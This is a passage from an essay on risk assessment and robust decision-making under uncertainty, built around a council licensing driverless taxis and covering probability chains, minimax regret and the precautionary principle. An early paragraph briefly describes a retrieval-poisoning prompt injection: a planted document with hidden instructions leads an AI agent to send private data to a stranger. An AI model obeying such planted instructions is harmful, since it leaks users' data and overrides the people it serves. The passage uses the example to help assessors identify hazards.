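Wisakanto and colleagues adapt to AI a method called probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme. Analysts of nuclear power stations use it to work out which sequences of events could damage the reactor core and how likely each sequence is, partly by combining the known failure rates of components. A neural network has no comparable set of components with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore keep the method's structure but rely much more on judgement for the numbers.

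Assessors begin by listing hazards. They can't list every way an AI system might do harm, so they work through four headings: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which people or parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item under these headings at its highest plausible level, with the others held fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They look for harm from failure, such as a wrong diagnosis, and harm from success, such as a well-executed cyberattack. Wisakanto and colleagues expect successes to cause the larger harms, and think that ordinary tests, which mostly look for errors, are worse at finding this kind of harm.

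Assessors next trace how each hazard could reach people. For example, an AI agent might look up answers in a store of documents. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the agent files it with the rest. Later, while answering a routine question, the agent retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends private data to a stranger. Assessors work forwards from what the system can do to the harm that could result, and backwards from a harm to what would have to happen first.

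Then they estimate each link on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened, and multiply. In the simplest case of misuse,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

where the vertical bar means "given". The taxi engineers could have reached their 0.1 in the same way. Say they see a 0.25 chance that the software cannot cope with losing the mobile network, a 0.8 chance of a long outage within ten years, and a 0.5 chance that the backup system then fails to stop the cars safely. The product is 0.1.

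When there are no failure records to support figures this exact, Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors choose from nine likelihood bands, from odds of between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion, and six severity bands, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. For every scenario, assessors record their assumptions, the quality of the evidence, their likely biases, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. Team members make their estimates separately, compare their reasoning where the estimates are far apart, and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified. A spreadsheet converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9 and reports the highest level for each aspect of the system, so that many minor scenarios cannot dilute a serious one.

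Keeping the highest estimate is a sensible precaution against complacency, but it makes the result pessimistic by design, so a council could not treat it as an expected harm and weigh it against lives saved. The method's bands, like those of a risk matrix, are also too wide for a close decision, since the top one includes both the engineers' 0.1 and the consultant's 0.3. The method looks better suited to deciding which of a hundred scenarios deserve serious work. Wisakanto and colleagues published an early version of the spreadsheet during its first user tests, so it was not yet clear whether separate teams would reach similar answers with it.

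### Long chains of guesses

Critics of such calculations object that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks far more reliable than the guesses themselves. The problem is clear in the taxi engineers' chain of estimates once they admit how unsure they are about each one.

| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software cannot cope with an outage | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Long outage within ten years | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
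| Backup fails to stop the cars safely | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Whole chain** | **0.012** | **0.1** | **0.36** |

A councillor who reads "0.1" would probably not guess that the same engineers could defend anything from about 1% to 36%. That range matters because the best licence changes at 16%. The ends of the range are less likely than the middle, because all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction, but that can easily happen if the same optimistic team made all three. Longer chains are worse, because if each of ten estimates is half what it should be, the answer is too low by a factor of about a thousand.

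An analyst can also make nearly any disaster look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps with a 0.7 chance each multiply to less than 3%. That figure might be right, but people who do this tend to forget that early steps often make later ones more likely. Butler and Finelli warned about the same mistake in engineers who treated separately written programs as independent. Analysts may also forget that the disaster could happen by another route.

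Part of the reply is that the bands are wide, so readers are unlikely to mistake "between one in ten and one in a hundred" for a measurement. Wisakanto and colleagues also say they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. I think most defenders would say a better reply is that the uncertainty was there before anyone wrote down the links, and that a single gut feeling of 0.1 hides more of it than the written links do.

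Writing the links down also helps the engineers decide what to test. If tests showed that the backup system fails only 20% of the time, the top of the range for the whole chain would drop to 0.09, and the full licence would have the best average even with the most pessimistic estimates for the other two links. Learning the exact chance of an outage, by contrast, would not settle the decision.

Breaking an estimate into links works when someone can test the links. When every link is an expert's guess about an AI system that does not exist yet, the breakdown gives critics more claims to dispute, but the final estimate is only as reliable as the experts' forecasts.

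### Invented disasters and underwriters

Analysing chains of events can only cover disasters that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that institutions methodically invent disaster scenarios and have insurance underwriters assess them.

Carpenter and colleagues take their model from American terrorism insurance. For a government programme, insurers had to estimate their losses if a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, in specified wind conditions. No such attack had ever happened, but with that much detail an insurer can count the buildings and workers in the path of the dust. The insurers only had to estimate losses, though. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask for the probability, which is harder to estimate, and the Atlanta exercise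 is no evidence that underwriters can estimate it.

In their procedure, an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe and sends it to a group of underwriters, who estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The underwriters meanwhile revise their estimates for disasters that have really happened. The agency combines the two sets of estimates, publishes them with the story, and starts on another story. For each kind of disaster $k$, the underwriters supply a yearly frequency $\lambda_k$ and an average loss $\xi_k$, so the expected yearly loss is

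$$\sum_{\text{observed}} \lambda_k \xi_k + \sum_{\text{imagined}} \lambda_k \xi_k$$

Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and the underwriters apart because a good story makes its events feel likely. Underwriters who did not help write a terrifying scenario can decide that it has almost no chance of happening. A detailed story can also suggest where someone could have intervened. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and attacks the New York subway. Carpenter and colleagues say the authorities could have monitored the AI queries and the laboratory supplies.

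They also calculate how much an analyst underestimates the risk by ignoring imagined disasters. If she has a chance $\pi$ of taking a given disaster into account anyway, her estimate is too low by $(1-\pi)\lambda\xi$ on average. Suppose the underwriters expect a network failure to cause a taxi disaster once a century and kill 40 people, an average of 0.4 deaths a year. If an analyst had a 25% chance of considering it, her estimate would be too low by an average of 0.3 deaths a year.

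This proves less than it seems to, because Carpenter and colleagues measure her error against the underwriters' estimate, which may be wrong. They acknowledge that there is "no reality check" on a disaster that has not happened. When they allow for mistakes about its size, they assume that the mistakes average out to zero. They also consider underwriters who panic, in which case the analyst who ignored the story can end up closer to the truth. There is still a strong case for inventing scenarios, since nobody can prepare for a disaster they have never considered, but a much weaker one for trusting the resulting totals.

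### How much knowledge is behind a number

Two people may both estimate a probability of 0.1, one after studying years of crash data and the other after ten minutes' thought. Aven and colleagues propose that analysts report the strength of their knowledge beside each probability. They judge that strength by how well the analyst can justify her assumptions, how much reliable and relevant data she has, whether experts agree, and how well anyone understands the phenomena involved.

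In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) recommend the same practice for AI, using the labels strong, moderate and weak. They reviewed studies of bias in hiring software and found that only one of 21 common measures could express uncertainty as a probability. Three-quarters of the time, researchers gave no estimate of how much their results might vary. Wilson and colleagues add that a careful assessment based on poor data should still be labeled weak, though it may be better work than a careless one based on good data.

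Analysts can also give a range. An engineer might put the probability of the fault at 0.05 to 0.3. Aven and colleagues insist that this means she is unwilling to be more exact, given what she knows, and not that a true probability lies somewhere in the range. The range is useful to the council because the full licence is better at 0.05 and the pilot is better at 0.3, which shows that her knowledge isn't enough to decide between them.

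However, the formula for expected harm doesn't include a label. With a fault probability of 0.1, the full licence scores 52 and the pilot 40, whether the knowledge behind the 0.1 is strong or weak. A follower of Savage would use the label to decide whether to wait, because new evidence is likely to change a weak estimate more than a strong one. If the council has to choose today, he would treat weak and strong estimates alike.

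### Ellsberg's urn

Many people would not treat them alike, and in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, used this to challenge Savage. In his example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and there are two choices to make.

| | Bet | Wins $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
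| First choice | A | red | 1/3 |
| | B | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Second choice | C | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| | D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

People commonly choose A over B and D over C because A and D have known odds. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers A to B because it is more likely to win must think red is more likely than black. Preferring D to C for the same reason means thinking black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more likely than red. The choices also break the sure-thing principle. C is A with a prize for yellow added, and D is B with the same prize added, so the addition should not change which bet someone prefers.

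Bayesians, who hold that rational people reason with subjective probabilities, can reply that this is a mistake, like misjudging a length in an optical illusion. But Ellsberg reported that some thoughtful people, including Savage, stuck to their choices after he showed them the conflict.

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, gave a more searching reply in the same year. Suppose a coin toss decides which bet you get. In one package, heads gives you A and tails gives you D. In the other, heads gives you B and tails gives you C. If you prefer A to B and D to C, you should prefer the first package, because it gives you the bet you prefer however the coin lands. Yet whatever the colour of the ball, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both offer a 50% chance of $100 and you have no reason to prefer either.

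Raiffa's argument makes the common choices look much odder, but it does not quite refute them. It assumes that someone who prefers each half of a package must prefer the whole. A person who rejects the sure-thing principle can reject that assumption too, on the grounds that the coin has removed the unknown odds she disliked. So a council that marks down the full licence because the odds of the fault are unclear is not plainly irrational, and Savage's theorem won't persuade it unless it already accepts his conditions. The council would still do well to write its estimate down, because the practical argument for doing so doesn't depend on the theorem.

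### Stating the weights

Analysts who want numbers for probabilities usually want them for values too. They ask people how heavily each kind of harm should count, calculate the results for each answer, and look for where the best option changes. Aven and colleagues mention several tools for this, including cost-benefit analysis, and note that they differ in how far the user must make different kinds of things comparable.

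For the taxis, the council can vary the weight it gives to a death caused and the chance of the fault together, while keeping the chance of a mixed system at 0.2.

| Each death caused counts as | Full licence is best if the chance of the fault is | Pilot is best | Refusal is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death prevented | below 16% | 16% to 54% | above 54% |
| 2 deaths prevented | below 6% | 6% to 32% | above 32% |
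| 3 deaths prevented | below 3% | 3% to 19% | above 19% |
| 5 deaths prevented | below 0.02% | 0.02% to 4% | above 4% |

A councillor who believes the engineers' 10% and gives one death caused the same weight as two deaths prevented will want the pilot. So will a colleague who believes the consultant's 30% and counts all deaths equally. They can vote together without agreeing on the probability or the weights. The retired inspector, who puts the probability at 60%, prefers refusal in every row. Arguing with him about the weights therefore won't change his preference, and the engineers should show him their test results instead.

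The table doesn't help a councillor who thinks the city must never license a machine that will kill someone, because no finite weight can express that view. It also doesn't help one who objects to adding up harms to different people, because the calculation requires it.

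## Choosing options that hold up across many assumptions

Two councillors can both vote for the pilot even though one believes the engineers and the other believes the consultant. Some analysts think the council should look for that kind of agreement from the start. It would look for a robust option, one that does acceptably under many assumptions even if it is best under few, rather than try to settle on one probability. Several methods can do this, and they differ in how much the council has to specify about probabilities, with minimax regret requiring nothing.

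### Minimax regret

Savage, whose theorem supports subjective probabilities, also proposed this rule, in 1951. The regret of an option in a given state is the gap between what it yields there and what the best option would have yielded. If $v(a,s)$ is the net number of lives that option $a$ saves in state $s$, then

$$\text{regret}(a,s) = \max_b v(b,s) - v(a,s)$$

where $b$ runs over all the options. The council finds the largest regret of each option and picks the option for which that figure is smallest.

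| | System is good | System is mixed | Hidden fault | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full licence | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Small pilot | 40 | 5 | 30 | 40 |
| Refusal | 100 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

If the cars turn out to be good, the pilot saves 60 lives when the full licence would have saved 100, so its regret is 40 lives. That is the pilot's largest possible regret. The largest possible regret is 200 lives for granting the full licence and 100 for refusing, so the pilot is the best choice by this measure.

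Savage was reviewing a book by the statistician Abraham Wald, who had studied maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Savage thought this rule too pessimistic. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe another problem with maximin. If a disaster happens in one scenario whatever the planner does, a planner who looks only at worst outcomes will choose based on tiny differences in how bad that disaster is and ignore large differences in other scenarios. Regret avoids this because it leaves out losses that the decision can't affect. If an earthquake would kill 1,000 people in the hidden-fault state whichever of the three options was chosen, every regret in the table would stay the same.

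Public bodies also like decision rules that don't require anyone to defend a probability, since a clear procedure makes it harder for firms to allege favouritism. Anderson and Zachary report that Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret each year to decide which projects to start for strengthening the electricity network.

Minimax regret does not generally amount to treating all the scenarios as equally likely, although people sometimes say it does. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options and three scenarios in which the rule picks an option that would not have the best average under any set of probabilities.

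### Working with a range

The council usually knows something about the odds, but minimax regret doesn't use that knowledge. It would treat the fault the same way whether its chance were one in two or one in a million. A middle course is to use an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities, when the evidence doesn't support a single figure.

Say the council is confident that the chance of the fault lies between 10% and 40%. Keep the chance of a mixed system at 0.2 and call the chance of the fault $q$, so that the chance of a good system is $0.8 - q$. The averages are then

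$$\text{full licence} = 100(0.8-q) + 2 - 200q = 82 - 300q$$

$$\text{pilot} = 60(0.8-q) + 1 - 30q = 49 - 90q$$

and zero for refusal.

| Chance of the fault | Full licence | Pilot | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52 | 40 | 0 |
| 20% | 22 | 31 | 0 |
| 30% | −8 | 22 | 0 |
| 40% | −38 | 13 | 0 |

The council can rule out refusal, because the pilot is better throughout the range. It can compare the other two options using break-even analysis, which finds the probability at which the better option changes. Setting $82 - 300q$ equal to $49 - 90q$ gives the 16%, and setting $49 - 90q$ equal to zero gives the 54%. The council only has to judge whether the fault's probability is above 16%, and doesn't need to decide between 25% and 35%, since the pilot is better at both.

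If the council can't answer that, it needs a rule for ranges that contain the break-even point. One cautious rule is to pick the option with the highest minimum average. Over the range from 10% to 40%, the minimum is −38 for the full licence, 13 for the pilot and 0 for refusal. Another is to pick the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is the furthest its average can fall below the best average at the same probability. The maximum regret is 51 for the full licence, 12 for the pilot and 52 for refusal. Both rules favour the pilot here.

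Someone still has to justify the range of assumptions. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) use election polls to show how little we can learn from data without making assumptions. In a poll from May 2024, fewer than 1.4% of the people approached responded, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. If a pollster assumes nothing about the people who didn't respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Polling more people at the same response rate would not narrow that range. The pollster can narrow it only with a different kind of data or with an assumption about how much the people who didn't respond could differ from those who did. The stronger the assumption, the less credible the result.

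More miles would not show how the taxis behave without the mobile network either, if the network never fails while they are driving. The council would learn much more by cutting off the network on a test track.

### How wrong the best guess can be

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a method called info-gap for people who have a best guess but don't know how far off it might be. The council first decides what result would be good enough. It then considers larger and larger errors in its estimate until each option no longer meets that requirement. The option that tolerates the largest error is the most robust.

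Suppose the council starts from the engineers' 10% and wants to save at least 20 lives on average. The full licence meets that requirement until the chance of the fault reaches about 21%, and the pilot meets it until about 32%, so the pilot can tolerate twice as large an error in the engineers' estimate. If the council insists on saving 45 lives, however, the pilot fails even at 10%, whereas the full licence would still meet the requirement if the chance were slightly higher. The method shows how raising the requirement reduces the error that each option can tolerate.

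Moshe Sniedovich, a specialist in operations research, objects that info-gap is poorly suited to severe uncertainty because it explores the neighbourhood of a guess that may be badly wrong. If the council started from the retired inspector's 60%, neither licence would meet the 20-life requirement, even if that estimate were exactly right. Sniedovich also argues that the method is a form of worst-case analysis under another name. Ben-Haim replies that info-gap aims for a good-enough result, and that looking for the worst case is useless when nobody can say how bad things could get. His reply explains why someone might prefer the method to maximin, but it doesn't improve the starting guess. Info-gap suits an engineer who has a decent estimate and worries about its precision better than it suits the council, whose advisers have three very different estimates.

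### Robust Decision Making

The methods so far compare existing options. Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND developed, also uses the comparison to design better ones.

For the taxis, the council would propose the three options and say what would count as failure, such as more deaths than under refusal. Analysts would then build a computer model with the uncertain quantities left open: how well the cars drive in rain, how often the network fails and for how long, how many taxis are on the road when it does, and how much safer human drivers become in the meantime. They would test each option against thousands of combinations of values for these quantities, each representing one possible future. Then they would look for conditions shared by the futures in which an option fails. They might find that the full licence does worse than refusal almost only when a long outage coincides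 with a backup system that can't stop the cars.

The council can use this to revise the option. It might grant the full licence on condition that every taxi carries a second, independent system for stopping without the network. Fitting the system takes time, so the fleet would save fewer lives if the cars are good, but it would do much less damage if they have the fault. Suppose the net results are 90 in the good state, 5 in the mixed state and −35 in the fault state. The average is now $73 - 125q$, which is better than any of the three original options when the chance of the fault is between about 5% and 58%. The engineers, who put that chance at 10%, and the consultant, who puts it at 30%, could both vote for the revised option. The inspector, who puts it at 60%, would expect a net loss of only 2 lives.

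The analysts then test the revised option against the same futures, find its remaining weaknesses and revise it again. Some plans also include changes to make later, as evidence arrives.

Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that this style of analysis suits public debate better than forecasting does. He thinks that when the future is this uncertain, analysis based on predictions can damage trust and get in the way of good decisions. He wants experts to use several models and work out the options with the people affected. His approach fits the taxi example, where the inspector may never accept the engineers' figure but could still tell them which kind of outage worries him.

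### Driverless cars in 500 futures

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves applied much of this approach to driverless cars. They compared a rule that allows companies to sell the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with rules that require them to be 75% or 90% safer. They tested these rules in 500 futures that differed in how quickly people bought the cars, how fast the cars improved, how much extra driving the cars caused, and whether ordinary cars became safer too (RAND, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, 2017).

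In most futures, early release saved more lives than waiting in the short run. Over the long run, waiting led at best to about the same number of deaths, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

One comparison has two cases. In the first, companies begin selling self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than human drivers. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of all miles driven. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second, the government waits for nearly perfect cars, which go on sale in 2040. People trust them more and adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

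The most important assumption is that wider use makes the cars improve faster, because their software learns from situations on the road. If so, a government that waits for better cars slows their improvement. People also take decades to replace their cars, so a late start delays the time when driverless cars do most of the driving.

Kalra and Groves found that waiting could come close to matching early release only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which they thought implausible. Waymo's record makes this look somewhat less implausible, because its cars were already crashing far less than human drivers when the fleet was small. But they were driving in only a few cities, so it doesn't follow that a small fleet could learn to drive everywhere.

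A second assumption matters more for the council. All three rules depend on a regulator being able to tell how safe the cars are when it releases them. Kalra's earlier work with Paddock had shown that it is impractical to establish this for deaths, and RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety. Since every rule starts with cars that really are safer than people, the study can't help the council decide what to do about a fleet that looks safer but has a hidden fault.

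Kalra thought the right standard for releasing the cars was probably somewhere between slightly better than people and nearly perfect. She did not conclude that governments should release them as soon as they beat the average driver, because one crash could set off a backlash that stops the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company he had co-founded, and said that neither he nor his companies had any influence on the report, which went through peer review. RAND also published an interactive version of the model, so readers can check the assumptions themselves.

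### Beyond cars

There is much less modelling of AI in general. The 2025 paper by Dominitz and Manski is mainly about whether machines will handle missing data better than people do, and they doubt that current kinds of AI will. Despite its title, the paper doesn't recommend a policy on superintelligence or a rule for choosing one. They describe maximin, minimax regret and averaging with subjective probabilities, and say that none is the single best rule. They do recommend care in choosing the set of possible states, because considering too few means claiming knowledge one doesn't have, while considering too many means ignoring credible evidence. They admit that they can't say exactly what makes a set realistic.

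Elsewhere in AI policy, the idea appears mostly as informal advice. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin for measures that people are unlikely to regret however AI develops. He said many measures against catastrophes would also make ordinary products more reliable and help with existing harms, such as chatbots' role in teenage suicides. This advice is a sensible place to begin, but it leaves out the harder cases, where a measure would be valuable if AI becomes very dangerous but wasteful otherwise.

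Modelling those cases would be difficult. Kalra and Groves could start from recorded road deaths and what analysts know about how fast people replace their cars. No one has comparable equations linking a rule about AI agents to the harm the agents would do, and experts would disagree about any model somebody proposed.

Climate researchers have shown that policies can be analyzed despite disagreement about models. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models from published components, such as forecasts of economic growth and estimates of the damage from warming. They worked out the best emissions policy under each model, then tested each policy in all 100 models. The policy with the smallest maximum regret stops net emissions by 2050. When they instead gave each model the same probability and optimized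 the average result, the resulting policy took nearly thirty years longer.

They attribute the urgency to emitting too much carbon being riskier than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much caused on average four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. A similar study of AI would need a comparable set of rival models.

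### Who chooses the futures

Critics say that these methods still depend on judgements of probability but make them harder to see. Minimax regret uses no explicit probabilities, but the council has to decide which states to include in the table. If it leaves out the hidden fault as too unlikely, the largest regrets become 0 for the full licence, 40 for the pilot and 100 for refusal, so the rule selects the full licence. Suppose instead that someone adds an even worse fault, with a net loss of 800 lives under the full licence and 120 under the pilot. The pilot's largest regret rises to 120 while refusal's stays at 100, so the rule selects refusal. A councillor who says the worse fault is too far-fetched to include is judging its probability, but the method doesn't record that judgement.

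Anderson and Zachary argue that a planner who avoids arbitrary probabilities may only end up making a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. They prove that if a planner is setting $n$ quantities that can vary smoothly, at most $n+1$ scenarios determine the answer under fairly mild conditions. If the city is choosing only the size of the fleet, at most two of its 500 scenarios determine the answer, and it could drop the other 498 without changing the result.

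This is a serious problem for minimax regret as an automatic rule. It is less of a problem for Robust Decision Making, which uses futures mainly to find weaknesses. The council learns that the full licence fails when a long outage coincides with a bad backup system, and then openly discusses whether that one condition is likely enough to matter. The objection applies again when analysts count the futures in which an option succeeds. "The pilot does well in 450 of 500 futures" sounds like a 90% chance of success, but the figure depends entirely on which 500 futures they generated. Kalra and Groves's result is less open to this objection because it held in all their futures, so it did not depend on how many there were of each kind.

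Anderson and Zachary's compromise is to limit the probabilities. Planners would agree on a few core scenarios, attach more extreme versions to each, and require only that each extreme version be less likely than its core. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) instead propose giving each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1 and multiplying every regret in that state by it. Standard decision theory in effect allows only 0 or 1. If the council gives the worse fault a degree of 0.5 and the others 1, the pilot's regret there drops from 120 to 60. Refusal's largest regret is still 100, so the pilot again has the smaller maximum regret.

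An imprecise probability is a set of probabilities for a fixed list of states, whereas a degree of membership represents doubt about what belongs on the list. The degrees don't have to add up to one, so the council can lower any of them without raising the others. Dominitz and Manski also allow a state for "none of the above", and propose that the user set limits on how good or bad its outcomes could be. This state resembles Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row and has the same difficulty.

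Adopting the proposal means accepting much of the objection, because the council again has to give every state a number and cannot test whether 0.5 was the right one. Dominitz and Manski themselves note that, for a finite list, weighting an average by the degrees leads to the same choices as weighting it by probabilities. If the council compares options by regret, though, it needs only a much rougher judgement. The pilot is the best option for any degree below about 0.83 for the worse fault, so councillors who would never agree on a figure could still agree on the vote.

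### An option nobody expects to win

Regret has another odd feature. Suppose the company also applies for a triple licence, with three times as many taxis, and the results grow in proportion. This option would save 300 lives if the cars are good and 30 if they are mixed, but cause a net loss of 600 lives if they have the fault.

| | Largest regret with three options | Largest regret with the triple licence added |
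|---|---|---|
| Full licence | 200 | 200 |
| Small pilot | 40 | 240 |
| Refusal | 100 | 300 |
| Triple licence | – | 600 |

The triple licence has by far the largest regret, so the council turns it down. But adding it to the options leads the council to choose the full licence over the pilot, because every smaller fleet is now compared with one that would save far more lives if the cars are good. A company that understood the rule could apply for the triple licence just to get the full one.

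Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitable decoy can make any option win if it is the single best one in at least one scenario. In one of their examples, a planner choosing among three projects builds only the second. If the third is withdrawn, the planner builds the first and second, even though the third would not have been built anyway. Choosing by regret can also lead to circular preferences, in which a planner comparing options two at a time prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z.

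Defenders of minimax regret can point to the economist Jörg Stoye, who derived the rule from eight conditions that he thought a reasonable rule should meet. One of them limits the influence of decoys. If a new option never does better than the best existing one in any scenario, adding it can't change the choice unless the planner picks the new option itself. The condition still allows the triple licence to change the choice, because the licence would save 300 lives if the cars are good. A defender could say that the council has learned something important, namely that caution would sacrifice more lives than it had thought if the cars are good.

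That reply is fair only if the company could build a fleet of that size, so the council should check which proposals are genuine before it calculates any regrets. The rule can't be repaired completely. Anderson and Zachary show that, with at least three options, any rule that uses a smooth function of regrets and is immune to this problem amounts to taking an average with some set of probabilities. They note that comparing each option with the median result, instead of the best one, makes decoys less effective. In the taxi example, the pilot then wins with or without the triple licence. Picking the option with the highest minimum average avoids the problem, because that rule scores each option independently of the others.

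### Several measures of robustness

Analysts can measure robustness in many ways, and different measures can favour different options. In the original taxi table, the full licence is the best option in two of the three states, the pilot has the smallest maximum regret, and refusal has the best worst-case outcome, so a council could defend any of the three as the robust choice.

The two rules for ranges can also conflict. If the council narrows the chance of the fault to between 10% and 20%, comparing minimum averages favours the pilot, with 31 against 22 for the full licence. This rule protects the council against a poor result. Comparing the largest possible shortfalls from the best average favours the full licence, with 9 against 12 for the pilot, because this rule protects the council against missing a much better result.

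Rennels and colleagues checked their climate result against this objection. They looked for the policy with the smallest average regret as well as the one with the smallest maximum regret, and found the two nearly identical until 2050. They concluded that the near-term advice doesn't depend much on how regret is measured.

This is encouraging, but it is hard to reconcile with their other finding. Anderson and Zachary point out that minimising average regret is mathematically the same as getting the best average result, if the options, units and probabilities are the same. Yet the policy with the best average result stopped emissions nearly thirty years later than the one with the smallest average regret, so the set-ups must have differed in some other way. One possible explanation is that the slower policy was not among the 100 compared on regret. Until the cause is clear, it is hard to say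 how much of the earlier end to emissions comes from avoiding regret.

Giving the taxis a full licence with the second stopping system would remove more of the disagreement than finding a better measure. This option has a largest regret of 35, compared with 40 for the pilot. It also has the best average throughout both ranges, from 10% to 20% and from 10% to 40%, so the two rules no longer conflict. It would not satisfy a councillor who looks only at the worst outcome, because it could still result in a net loss of 35 lives and refusal could not.

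## Ruling out the worst outcomes first

The councillor who rejects even the revised licence because of its worst outcome is taking a precautionary view. Precaution means restricting an activity because it might cause grave harm, before anyone has proved the harm or knows its probability. Many laws and treaties mention a "precautionary principle", but people use the term for at least three different claims, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

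### Three claims with one name

The mildest claim is that lack of proof does not justify delay. The *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that when there is a threat of serious or permanent damage, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under this claim, the council may act on the hidden fault before anyone has shown that it exists, but it can still reject a particular measure because it costs too much.

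A second claim is that the developer must prove the activity safe, rather than opponents having to prove it harmful. MacLeod's *Unifying the Precautionary Principle* (2004) sorts nine published versions of the principle and points out that shifting the burden of proof is different from restricting the activity, though writers often treat it as the most extreme restriction. How much it restricts depends on what the developer has to prove. Under one version, advocates must show that the risks "aren't unreasonable", and under another they must show that there will be no harm at all. The taxi company could never meet the second standard, since even good cars cause ten deaths in the example. Requiring statistical proof about deaths would also amount to a ban, because the company would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, which it can't do without a licence.

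The third claim is that some outcomes are so grave that the council must rule them out, whatever it gives up to do so. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) quotes a European conference on the seas, which declared that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety justifies stopping an activity. Some milder rules require a margin of safety or the best available technology. For the taxis, those might mean a lower speed limit than the tests support, or the second stopping system.

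Sunstein calls the first claim a truism, useful mainly against companies that demand unambiguous evidence of harm before accepting any rule. Most of the dispute is about the other two claims.

### What maximin does with the taxis

Maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is the simplest formal version of the third claim:

$$\text{choose the } a \text{ that maximises } \min_s v(a,s)$$

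where $v(a,s)$ is again the net number of lives that option $a$ saves in state $s$. The worst outcomes are −200 for the full licence, −30 for the pilot and 0 for refusal, so the council refuses.

The rule would also reject the full licence if good cars saved 10,000 lives instead of 100. The full licence would then save an average of 6,982 lives on the engineers' probabilities, but its worst outcome would still be −200. The decision would be the same even if the chance of the fault were one in a billion, because the rule uses only the worst outcome in each row of the table.

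Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts both maximin and minimax regret as forms of precaution. For the taxis, minimax regret selects the pilot but maximin does not. So even a council that has agreed to be precautionary, and on every number in the table, still has to choose between the two rules.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to leave people worse off. He allows exceptions where the worst outcome is fairly likely or extremely bad, but maximin adds nothing in those two cases because an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would rule that outcome out anyway. The more interesting exception is where nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes.

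### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to specify when a choice should be based on the worst case. Sunstein (2024) retells his example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B is the sensible choice, because the extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot.

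Gardiner took his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice but thought it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Rawls's three conditions are that the person choosing has no reliable probabilities, that she cares little about gaining more than the minimum the cautious option guarantees, and that the other options have outcomes she could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threats have to be realistic.

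The taxi decision fails this test, but a smaller request from the same company might pass. Suppose the company wants to remove the remote shut-off from its cars because the safety check adds a few seconds to each trip, and nobody can estimate the chance that the city will have to stop the whole fleet at once.

| Condition | Licensing the taxis | Removing the shut-off |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities | Partly met: the advisers' figures run from 10% to 60% | Met |
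| Little to gain above the guaranteed minimum | Not met: up to 100 lives | Met: a few seconds a trip |
| Other options have outcomes one can hardly accept | Arguable for the full licence, doubtful for the pilot | Met: a faulty fleet that nobody can stop |

The second condition, that the decision-maker cares little about gains beyond the guaranteed outcome, matters most here. Refusing the taxis guarantees that human drivers will keep killing people at the usual rate, and a council can't honestly say that it cares little about saving 100 of those people. Gardiner's principle therefore gives no reason to refuse the taxis, though it gives a good reason to keep the shut-off.

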